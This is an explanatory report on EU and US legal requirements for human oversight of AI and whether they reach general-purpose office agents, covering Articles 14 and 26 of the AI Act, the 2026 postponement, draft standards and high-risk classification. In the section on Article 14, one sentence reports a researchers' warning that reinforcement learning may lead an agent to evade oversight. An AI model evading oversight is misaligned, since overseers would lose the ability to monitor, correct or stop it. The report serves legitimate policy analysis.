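# Legal requirements for human oversight of AI and whether they reach general-purpose agents

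## What human-oversight laws require and what a general-purpose agent is

A human-oversight mandate is a legal duty to ensure that a person can supervise, review, overrule or stop an AI system, or takes part in its decisions. The European Union has enacted several, as have American states including California and Colorado. These mandates share a modest idea, which Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, described to Andrews in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* as a person's ability to step in or overrule an algorithm's decision.

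Legislators wrote most of these laws with single-purpose software in mind, such as a program that scores loan applications. Companies sell general-purpose agents for a wide range of tasks, and these agents plan and take actions, such as browsing, sending email or running code, with few human steps in between. Whether a mandate applies to such an agent depends on what triggers the mandate, and how much it achieves depends on what it requires the human to do.

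### Four kinds of mandate

The laws put the human in different places.

- A duty to design for oversight: the EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 regulation on AI, requires companies to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, according to the European Commission's edition of *Article 14*.
- A duty to assign a supervisor: an organisation that uses a high-risk system must give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, under the European Commission's edition of *Article 26* of the same Act.
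- A right to human review: under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a person who loses out on a job, loan or home after software materially influenced the decision may ask for a human to reconsider it, "to the extent commercially reasonable".
- A ban on machine-only decisions: in California a health insurer's software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, a judgment that the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), reserves for licensed clinicians.

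These rules require very different amounts of human work. The design duty is to make oversight possible, so a company can do most of what it requires before the first customer switches the product on. The duty to assign a supervisor requires a person to be in place while the system runs, but does not specify how many of its outputs that person must look at. Colorado's right to review applies only after a bad outcome and only on request, so the original decision stands for everyone who does not ask. A ban on machine-only decisions is the most demanding because it requires a person in every decision it covers.

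Many statutes combine a near-ban on certain automated decisions with a right to human review. For example, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person in which no human takes a meaningful part. It has exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and consent. When an exception applies, the organisation must provide safeguards, which may include a right to obtain human intervention, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*.

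California's Senate Bill 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, has a similar double structure. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) gives its two main rules. Employers may not rely solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and when they rely primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information. The bill's author named it the No Robo Bosses Act, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) called it the first law of its kind in the nation. Employers have until 1 July 2027 to prepare, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

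A ban on decisions made "solely" by machine barely constrains an employer if a manager who clicks "confirm" without reading counts as having made the decision. SB 947 addresses this problem with a duty to corroborate. Colorado's legislators addressed it in their definition of meaningful human review, which requires that the reviewer have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not "default to the system output".

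### Providers, deployers and automation bias

Two parties carry most of the duties. The EU AI Act defines a provider as the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. It defines a deployer as the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as an employer or a hospital. The European Commission's edition of *Article 3* adds that someone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer. Colorado's statute divides the duties in much the same way but calls the provider a developer.

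Agents often involve a third company, the provider of the underlying model. Most agents run on a general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for a model that can do a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into many products. A start-up may sell an agent built on a model it rents from a large laboratory. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the law then regulates both the model and the system around it, and that their providers may be different firms with different obligations.

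Human supervisors are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Article 14 names this bias and requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a way that lets its overseers remain aware of it. This duty is an awkward fit for the provider, who writes the instructions and designs the screen, because the bias occurs in the deployer's office, under the deployer's deadlines. Walter told Andrews that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea, and also noted the opposite failure, in which people distrust a system whose decision was sound.

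### How a general-purpose agent works

An agent works in a loop. Suppose a user asks one to find last month's unpaid invoices and remind the customers. The model receives this goal and a list of the tools it can use. It produces a plan and then a tool call, which is a structured request for the surrounding software to do something, in this case to search a folder. The software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then runs again on the longer input and produces the next tool call, which might be to open a spreadsheet, look up an address, draft an email or send it. If a file is missing, the next call may be to search the user's inbox, which the user never mentioned. The loop ends when the model produces a closing message instead of another tool call.

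OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle in the company's coding agent and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, between one user message and the next. Nannini and colleagues consider the use of outside tools the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. They say agents also plan, take intermediate steps without approval for each one, change things in the outside world (by sending an email, making a payment or altering a database) and adjust the plan based on results.

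The best public figures on how many steps an agent takes between instructions concern Claude Code, a coding agent made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session contained about four prompts from the user, and each prompt set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only about 20% of those on how to do it. The sample leaves out unattended runs, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, so it probably understates how much agents do without a person present.

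The agent took about twelve actions per prompt from an expert, compared with about five from a novice. A law that requires a competent supervisor may therefore produce one who lets the agent do more between prompts.

Claude Code requires the user to approve each action by default, but users can turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work, and argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without having to approve every action. The argument has some merit, but Anthropic sells agents, and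 an interruption rate counts only the problems that users noticed.

Among developers who build their own products on Anthropic's models, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of the roughly one million tool calls in the sample appeared irreversible. But Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which a later review cannot undo. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where undoing a change is routine, so the share of irreversible actions could be higher in other kinds of office work.

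### What brings a mandate into force

No human-oversight mandate covers all software. Each applies only when a specific fact, its trigger, is true, so the trigger determines whether an agent is covered. In the EU, being an agent is not itself a trigger. The European Commission explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that agents are not a separate category under the Act and that the ordinary rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models apply to them. It calls its thinking on the subject "only preliminary".

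One trigger for oversight duties is the system's purpose. The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed for oversight and to have an assigned supervisor, and a system is high-risk because of its intended purpose. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission's edition of *Article 3* defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, as specified in the instructions, the promotional and sales material and the technical documentation. The classification therefore depends heavily on how the provider describes the system. A program advertised for ranking job applicants has an obvious purpose. For a product advertised for any task, one can argue that it has no particular purpose, which would leave it outside the high-risk category, or that it has every purpose, which would place it inside.

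Other mandates depend on the type of decision. According to GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR*, the article applies where a solely automated decision has legal effects for a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Colorado's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026), covers consequential decisions, meaning decisions on a person's access to something important, such as a job, credit, housing, insurance or health care. Whether a mandate of this kind applies depends mainly on what the software did to a person and less on how it was advertised, although a statute's exceptions can make the advertising relevant.

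A sector trigger depends first on who is using the software. California's SB 1120 applies to health care plans and disability insurers when they check whether a treatment is medically necessary (utilization review). According to the text reproduced by AGORA, it covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that they use for this review. That description excludes very little software, so the law's limits come from the kind of company and what it uses the tool for. An employer that used identical software to judge a request for sick leave would fall outside this statute.

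The last trigger is the capability of the underlying model. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which is a risk specific to models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. According to Nannini and colleagues, a model enters this class if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations or if the European Commission designates it. The Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive for designation, and that the provider must then manage risks that include the model's use in agents. This trigger applies whatever task the customer has in mind. But the duties require the provider to manage risk and don't require a human to review an agent's decision about a particular job applicant, so they are a human-oversight mandate only in a loose sense.

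Nannini and colleagues conclude that which rules apply to an agent depends on the domain it works in, the kind of outside action it performs and whose rights that action affects. Internal design makes little difference, they find, because the great majority of agents are language models that call tools. They sort agents into nine categories, including customer service, recruitment, coding and finance, and list the rules that apply to each. The scheme works well for a product that does one job, but a general-purpose agent can move from one category to another between two prompts.

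### An office agent with three tasks

Claude Cowork, which Anthropic launched in January 2026, is one such product. *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a general-purpose AI agent that could read, analyse, change and create files on a user's computer. At first, only subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month could try it. By May, a three-week sample of 1.2 million sessions covered more than 600,000 organisations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work*. Anthropic sorted the sessions into 20 kinds of work, and about half fell under business operations and text-based work.

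According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Cowork*, customers state what they need and the agent decides how to do it. Cowork works across folders, a browser and connected tools, and it can run on a schedule with nobody at the computer. It needs the user's approval to delete anything, and a permission setting makes it show its plan and wait before any significant step. Anthropic says Cowork uses the same approach as Claude Code, so the figures on coding sessions are a reasonable but rough guide to how it behaves.

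A hypothetical office agent of this type has access to a company's email, a browser and the shared files, and its provider advertises it for any task. The subscribing company is the deployer, and one of its managers gives the agent three jobs in a week.

On Monday the manager asks the agent to fix a fault in the company's ordering software. It reads the code, edits several files, runs the tests and saves the new version. On Tuesday the manager gives it eighty job applications to rank. It compares each CV with the advertisement, enters a score and a one-line explanation in a spreadsheet, and drafts rejections for the bottom sixty. On Wednesday a customer writes with a claim or a complaint. The agent looks up the customer's file and the relevant terms, works out what the company owes, if anything, and prepares a reply.

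The software, provider, contract and sales brochure are the same on all three days. Only the instruction differs, which changes who bears the consequences. On Monday it is the company itself, on Tuesday it is eighty applicants who may never learn that an agent read their CVs, and on Wednesday it is one customer. The manager may read every rejection and reply before it goes out, or may have switched approval off weeks ago.

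## The EU AI Act's human-oversight article and its postponement

The office agent's task on Tuesday, ranking job applicants, is close to the core of what the EU's oversight rules cover. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses of AI. Article 14 governs how the provider builds such software, and Article 26 governs how the deployer runs it. Neither article applies yet, because in July 2026, six days before both were due to take effect for hiring software, the EU postponed them by sixteen months.

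If an agent sold for any task counts as high-risk when a customer uses it to screen CVs, these two articles set out the obligations of its provider and its user. Whether it does count as high-risk is a separate question of classification.

### What the provider must build

The first of Article 14's five paragraphs contains the general duty to design for oversight. It mentions "human-machine interface tools", meaning the screens and controls through which a person follows and directs the system. A hiring tool that produced a list of names, with no reasons and no way to change the order, would have trouble meeting this duty.

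Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when people use the system as intended and when they misuse it in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. The paragraph gives particular weight to risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. Oversight is therefore an additional safeguard, and a provider can't use it to excuse an inaccurate system.

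Under paragraph 3, the measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the product where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For the CV task, the provider might make the software hold each rejection until someone has opened the application, or it might write instructions telling the employer to check a sample every week. Both are oversight measures under the Act, but the first is much harder for a busy office to skip.

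Because the paragraph refers to autonomy, an agent that takes dozens of actions after one instruction should need stronger measures than a program that returns a single score, but the paragraph gives no scale for deciding how much stronger.

Paragraph 4 is the most specific. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

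- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for a human decision;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

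An inspector can check whether a stop button works. It is much harder to check whether a manager remains aware of her own bias.

Agents also make the apparently simple abilities more difficult. Suppose the manager notices a mistake and stops the agent after it has sent twenty of the sixty rejections. No control on the manager's screen can reverse those twenty. A program that only writes scores to a spreadsheet doesn't have this problem. For an agent that acts outside the company, a safe state probably requires a pause before the action, because stopping the agent afterward doesn't undo what it did.

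Nannini and colleagues argue that any technical standard for Article 14 must address the gap in oversight that arises when a system carries out many steps by itself. They also warn that reinforcement learning, a method of training that rewards a model for its results, may lead an agent to evade oversight. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts over time in ways that nobody can trace. On that reading, some agents could not lawfully do high-risk work in the EU once the rules apply, even if the customer's staff monitored them attentively.

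### Where the Act does require a person to confirm

Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification, such as matching the faces in a camera feed against a database. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies are obvious users of the technology, so the strictest human check in Article 14 may be missing where a false match does the most harm.

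It is also the only part of the article that requires human approval before an action is taken. The rest of Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, without requiring a person to take or approve each decision.

Commentators often blur this distinction by describing the Act as a "human in the loop" rule, as McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, does. In technical usage the phrase means that a person intervenes in every action. The power to override an output "in any particular situation" presupposes a system whose outputs otherwise stand. As far as Article 14 is concerned, a lender's software could process thousands of applications without anyone approving them one by one, provided that competent people could follow what it was doing, correct it and stop it. (A separate rule in data-protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone.)

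Because of this misreading, an employer may believe that it must assign a person to every decision, and so give up on a system that the Act would have allowed. Or it may believe that having a manager click to approve every decision is enough, even when the manager has no means of understanding the output and so lacks the abilities that paragraph 4 requires.

### What the deployer owes, and who pays

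*Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a summary by the German electrical engineering association VDE, lists the duties that Article 26 places on deployers in addition to appointing competent supervisors. Deployers must run the system according to the provider's instructions, implement the oversight measures, ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise.

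An employer's duties therefore depend heavily on the instructions for use. If those instructions recommend checking a weekly sample of rejections, an employer who does so has done most of what the law requires. Neither article sets a minimum time for checking a decision or prevents the manager who gave the agent its task from also acting as its overseer, even if she has the strongest reason to want the job finished quickly.

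Under Article 99 of the Act, providers and deployers face the same maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount is the maximum. The fine falls on the company that broke its duty, and an employee it appoints as overseer does not become a deployer by doing that job.

National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, but the Commission's AI Office will supervise many agents. The amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the Office exclusive competence over systems built on a general-purpose AI model when the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the system. If a large laboratory sells an office agent that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises the laboratory, while a national authority supervises the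 employer that uses the agent. If a start-up builds an agent on another company's model, a national authority supervises the start-up. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), national authorities also keep control in areas that include law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions.

McClune complains that nobody says exactly how to comply with the oversight rules or how to enforce them. She overstates the point about enforcement. She is closer to the truth about compliance, because the document that should explain how to comply is still a draft.

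### From general words to tests

"Effectively overseen" is too vague for an engineer to test. The EU usually addresses this problem with a harmonised standard, a technical document that translates a legal requirement into specifications. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards at the Commission's request. Providers do not have to follow them, but they have a strong incentive to. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the law presumes that a system complies if it conforms to a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal.

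The human-oversight standard began as part of a draft called prEN 18229-1, which also covered logging and transparency, but the committee has since split that draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May draft of Part 1, covers only logging. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg, lists human oversight separately as Part 3, or prEN 18229-3. Guidance from before the split, including VDE's, still refers readers to Part 1 for human oversight.

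The German edition of the new draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), divides oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review of what the system has already done, intervention by a person after an alert, and continuous monitoring by a person while the system runs. Because the draft counts retrospective review as oversight, it is good evidence that Article 14 does not put a human in every decision. Other clauses cover the time available to react, overseers who have too much to watch, and cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Fast agents will often raise all of these problems.

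In December 2025, before the standard was ready, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), issued a guide to Article 14, developed through a national pilot scheme with companies. The guide is not binding, but it is more concrete than the Act. Its most distinctive proposal is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether its overseers notice. In one example, the software of a smart insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor passes by marking it as wrong and entering the correct dose. In another, an official who awards family aid must catch an amount that doesn't fit the family's income and needs.

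The provider supplies this mode, and the deployer uses it in training and before launch. AESIA restricts it to test environments because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. The restriction is sensible, but it weakens the test, because a doctor who is looking for mistakes in a training session may be much less alert on an ordinary afternoon after two hundred correct doses.

AESIA also recommends that the system record what it proposed and what the responsible person finally did. An employer or inspector can then calculate how often the overseer changes a proposal. A rate near zero may mean that the proposals are excellent or that nobody is reading them, and the planted errors help to distinguish the two.

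| What Article 14 requires | Draft standard, as published by DIN | AESIA's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Measures that match risk and autonomy | Retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention or continuous monitoring | Usually, a person validates each action |
| Awareness of automation bias | Testing for automation bias | Training and deliberate errors in a test environment |
| Power to disregard, override or reverse | Separate functional requirements for each | Records of the proposed and the final action |
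| A stop that leads to a safe state | Requirements for the transition to a safe state | Immediate deactivation, with a plan to keep the service running |
| Two-person check on biometric matches | A technical block on unreviewed matches, and independent reviewers | A procedure for two separate verifications |

The first row shows a disagreement between AESIA's guide and a European draft. AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many, and it discourages systems that act first and let a person reverse the result later. This goes beyond Article 14 and fits poorly with the draft, which includes retrospective review. AESIA also concedes that validating every action is often impossible at high volume.

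The amount of checking the guide's advice requires depends on what counts as an action. Its examples concern outcomes, such as a dose or a grant. On that reading, the manager in Tuesday's task would check eighty rankings, which would take an afternoon. If she also had to approve every file the agent opened, it would be faster to read the CVs herself.

The oversight standard is late. According to the European Parliament, CEN and CENELEC missed an initial deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. A Council of the EU presentation on the standards gives the extended deadline as August 2026, but the oversight standard was not ready then either. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the two bodies adopted in October 2025. They asked for a small group of experts to finish the six most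 delayed drafts and aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Those six drafts could go straight to publication after a positive vote at the public consultation stage.

That timetable was tight. The German consultation on the oversight draft ran until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. As of that month, one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had appeared, and the others were still under development.

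A civil society organisation has also complained that the standards bodies need not publish information about individuals involved in the work. In September 2025 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency and inclusiveness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025). Cost is a smaller obstacle to public access, as DIN charges at least €105.20 for its edition of the oversight draft.

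### The postponement

The main official argument for delaying the law was that the standards were late. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to simplify the Act (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). It was part of a larger package that also included changes to data-protection law.

The negotiators had to finish before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules would otherwise begin to apply. They had hoped to agree in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they were still divided over how to treat products already covered by EU safety legislation. They reached a deal in May. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament adopted the text on 16 June. The Council gave final approval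 on 29 June, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July.

It set new dates for Articles 14 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned, to AI in products covered by the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I.

The Act's hiring rules had not begun to apply in August 2026, though some news reports that month said they had. The mistake is understandable because 2 August 2026 remained the Act's general starting date, and many of its other provisions took effect that day.

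The European Parliament and Council used the regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, to defend the delay. Standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that member states had to set up. Applying the rules on time would therefore have risked significantly higher costs for companies and ineffective application of the rules. The Parliament and Council also warned that without shared guidance, countries might interpret the same words differently.

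The argument about national authorities is strong, because a company with a question about Article 14 may have had nobody to ask. The argument about standards is weaker, because standards are optional and Article 14's requirements have been fixed since 2024. A provider could have built a system that shows its reasons on screen and has a working stop button before standards defined these features, though it would have risked an inspector later disagreeing about the details.

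The delay mainly harms people outside the negotiations. Employers that use hiring software no longer need a competent overseer by the spring of 2027, as they would have under the old timetable. An applicant whom the software rejects that spring would find it hard to accept the recitals' description of the package as simplification "without reducing the level of protection".

Some of the loss may outlast the delay, because the Act has a grace period for systems already on the market. According to the recitals, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the starting date may keep selling the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as the design remains unchanged. The postponement gives providers sixteen more months to release hiring software that qualifies. The exemption ends if the design changes significantly. Agents may benefit less than conventional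 software, since their providers often replace the underlying model, but the recitals don't say whether a new model counts as a significant change.

### What else the amendment changed

The amendment postponed the human-oversight duty but did not change its wording. The European Commission's consolidated edition of the Act marks every passage the amendment added or altered, and it marks nothing in Article 14.

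The amendment did, however, narrow the range of products the text covers by redefining "safety component", a term that helps decide which AI in a regulated product is high-risk. A component now qualifies only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Software intended solely for convenience, efficiency or user assistance does not qualify.

Apart from a few provisions, the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements, including ones on human oversight, into the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For certain other products, such as medical devices and toys, the Commission may limit specific requirements of the Act where sector law already provides equivalent protection. Whether this weakens oversight will depend on how strictly the Commission judges equivalence.

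The amendment also weakened a duty that applies to office agents whatever their classification. Article 4 used to require every provider and deployer of AI to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, the knowledge to use AI systems sensibly. It now requires them to take measures to support the development of that literacy. The European Parliament and Council justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies. Article 26 still requires trained overseers for high-risk systems, but this requirement does not cover the manager who uses an agent to fix the ordering software, whose training falls under the weaker Article 4 duty.

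## When a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk under EU law

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act bind the provider and the customer of an office agent only if the agent is a high-risk AI system under Article 6. The provider decides whether it is before selling the agent, and no authority has to approve that decision in advance.

The fullest guide to the test is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released on 19 May. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, an article from the software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July, and promised final guidelines by the end of the year. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version, so the draft may still change.

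Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from them, so a provider that disagrees with the guidelines will need to document its reasons.

### From AI system to high-risk system

The product must first be an AI system, which the Act defines as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. An agent built on a language model clearly meets this definition. Nannini and colleagues find that agents satisfy every element of it, including the reference to influencing "physical or virtual environments", which covers sending an email or changing a file. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers companies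 anywhere in the world that place AI systems on the EU market.

The next step is to establish the system's intended purpose. The Act distinguishes this from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is by definition use outside that purpose. The provider must determine the intended purpose before the product goes on sale, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

The provider then compares the intended purpose with Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice and democracy. Working in one of these areas is not enough. The system must be intended for one of the specific uses listed there, which for hiring means the recruitment or selection of people, in particular placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating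 candidates. (AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, but an office agent will rarely qualify that way.)

If the purpose matches, the provider can still claim an exception under Article 6(3). There are four, for systems intended to:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed;
- detect patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
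- do preparatory work for an assessment.

A provider that claims an exception must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can re-examine the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. A system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate traits such as their performance at work, reliability or health, cannot qualify for an exception.

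### How the Commission treats a product for any task

For a product with many possible uses, the European Commission looks at everything the provider tells its customers, including contracts, terms of service, usage policies and sales material. If these present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

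On this reading, a product advertised for any task is intended for every purpose its provider has not ruled out. A sentence in the terms of service does not rule out use in hiring if the provider's examples or general presentation promote that use. The limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

The rule removes an incentive for providers to describe their agents vaguely. Without it, a vague description could mean lighter duties, even for an agent that did the same work as dedicated recruitment software. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, welcome the rule as "much-needed clarity" on whether a provider's own description of its product is decisive.

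A provider could still challenge the rule in court. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and a provider that never mentions hiring has arguably specified nothing about it. The Commission uses foreseeability to help decide what a broad product is for, but the Act uses that concept to describe misuse. And Article 25 refers to general-purpose systems that become high-risk only when someone changes their purpose, which suggests that breadth alone is not enough to make a system high-risk. The Commission can reasonably reply to this last point that such systems still exist under its reading, because some providers will exclude the high-risk uses properly.

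A more practical weakness is that the Commission asks providers to describe excluded uses consistently but does not ask them to block those uses technically. A provider may therefore be able to exclude hiring in all its documents while its agent still ranks CVs for anyone who asks.

### Human reviewers, linked systems and the exceptions

Under the Annex III chapter of the European Commission's draft, having a person make the final decision does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. Human involvement does not change what the system is for, and the Act requires oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight can't also exempt them. In one example, software ranks candidates for recruiters, who may review or override the ranking. The software is still high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. The human role matters only as evidence for an exception,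 for example to show that the software merely prepares material for a person who does the assessing.

A provider also cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting an agent into components. An agent might use one component to extract qualifications from CVs, another to compare them with the job advertisement and a third to draft emails. The extraction component might qualify for an exception if sold alone. But the Commission assesses the components as one system if together they materially influence a decision about an individual, and it expressly extends this to agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A component keeps its exception only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not feed into the decision.

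The Commission's hiring examples show how little may separate an exempt task from a high-risk one.

| Task | Classification in the draft | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking applicants or scoring their suitability | High-risk | It influences who advances |
| Checking applicants' backgrounds and giving each a risk level | High-risk | It involves profiling, so no exception is available |
| Writing a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and skills | Exempt | It is a narrow procedural task |
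| Writing the same description and choosing the required skills | High-risk | It can affect applicants' prospects |
| Organising the information in CVs into a searchable database | Exempt | It has no material effect on selection |
| Scheduling interviews | Exempt | It is purely logistical |
| Helping a job-seeker tailor a CV | Outside Annex III | The candidate controls the use |

An office agent could do all seven tasks in an afternoon. The exceptions depend on what the provider intends the system to do, so a provider that offers both scheduling and ranking can't claim an exemption for the product based on the scheduling. The two job-description tasks are especially hard to distinguish in an agent, since the only difference may be whether the manager's prompt includes a list of skills.

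### The office agent with two different brochures

Suppose the office agent's provider advertises help with anything on a manager's desk, and its website shows the agent shortlisting candidates. The agent is an AI system, its advertised purposes include recruitment, and recruitment is in Annex III. None of the exceptions applies to Tuesday's task. The agent scores the eighty applicants before any human has assessed them. The European Commission does not regard scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task, and it does not count a specific evaluation of a case as preparation. The agent also uses personal data to judge how well someone would do a job, which is almost certainly profiling.

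The agent is therefore high-risk, and Articles 14 and 26 will apply to it once the postponement ends. It would still be high-risk if the manager read all eighty CVs herself, or if the provider banned its use for hiring in the terms of service but left the demonstration online.

On a literal reading, the classification applies to the whole product, so the agent is a high-risk system even when it repairs the ordering software. Article 14 requires oversight measures that match the risk and context, so oversight of the repair could be light. But the provider would still have to document and assess the whole product as a high-risk system. This gives the provider a strong commercial reason to exclude hiring or sell a separate recruitment edition.

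If the provider instead excludes every Annex III use in all its materials, removes the demonstration and tells its sales staff to turn recruiters away, the agent is no longer high-risk. Repairing software is not an Annex III use, and preparing a reply to a customer's claim probably isn't either. The entries for private services cover the creditworthiness of individuals and the risk assessment and pricing of life and health insurance, not working out what a company owes on a claim. Nannini and colleagues are more cautious and mark customer-service agents as high-risk if a company integrates them into credit or insurance decisions.

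For Monday's and Wednesday's work, neither company would have duties under Articles 14 and 26. According to the European Commission's help page about agents, separate transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026 if the provider intends the agent to interact with people or generate content. These rules may require that a customer be told a machine is involved, but they don't require anyone to supervise it.

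The same agent can therefore be inside or outside the high-risk category depending on how its provider markets it. There is some reason for this, since an employer that reads a consistent exclusion of high-risk uses has at least been warned. The exclusion helps the eighty applicants only if the manager follows it.

### When the employer becomes the provider

If the manager gives the restricted agent the eighty applications anyway, her employer may take on a new legal role. Under Article 25(1), a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider if it does one of three things:

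- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these fits the restricted office agent. The employer would then have to ensure that the agent meets Article 14's design requirements, assemble technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Few employers could do this for software they rent and cannot inspect.

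It is unclear whether a single prompt amounts to a change of intended purpose. The Act defines that purpose based on the provider's statements, and a manager who ignores them once looks more like a user misusing a product than a provider giving it a new purpose. The case for treating the employer as a provider is stronger if it writes the use into company policy or builds a saved workflow that sends every application through the agent. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that should explain when each of the three situations arises.

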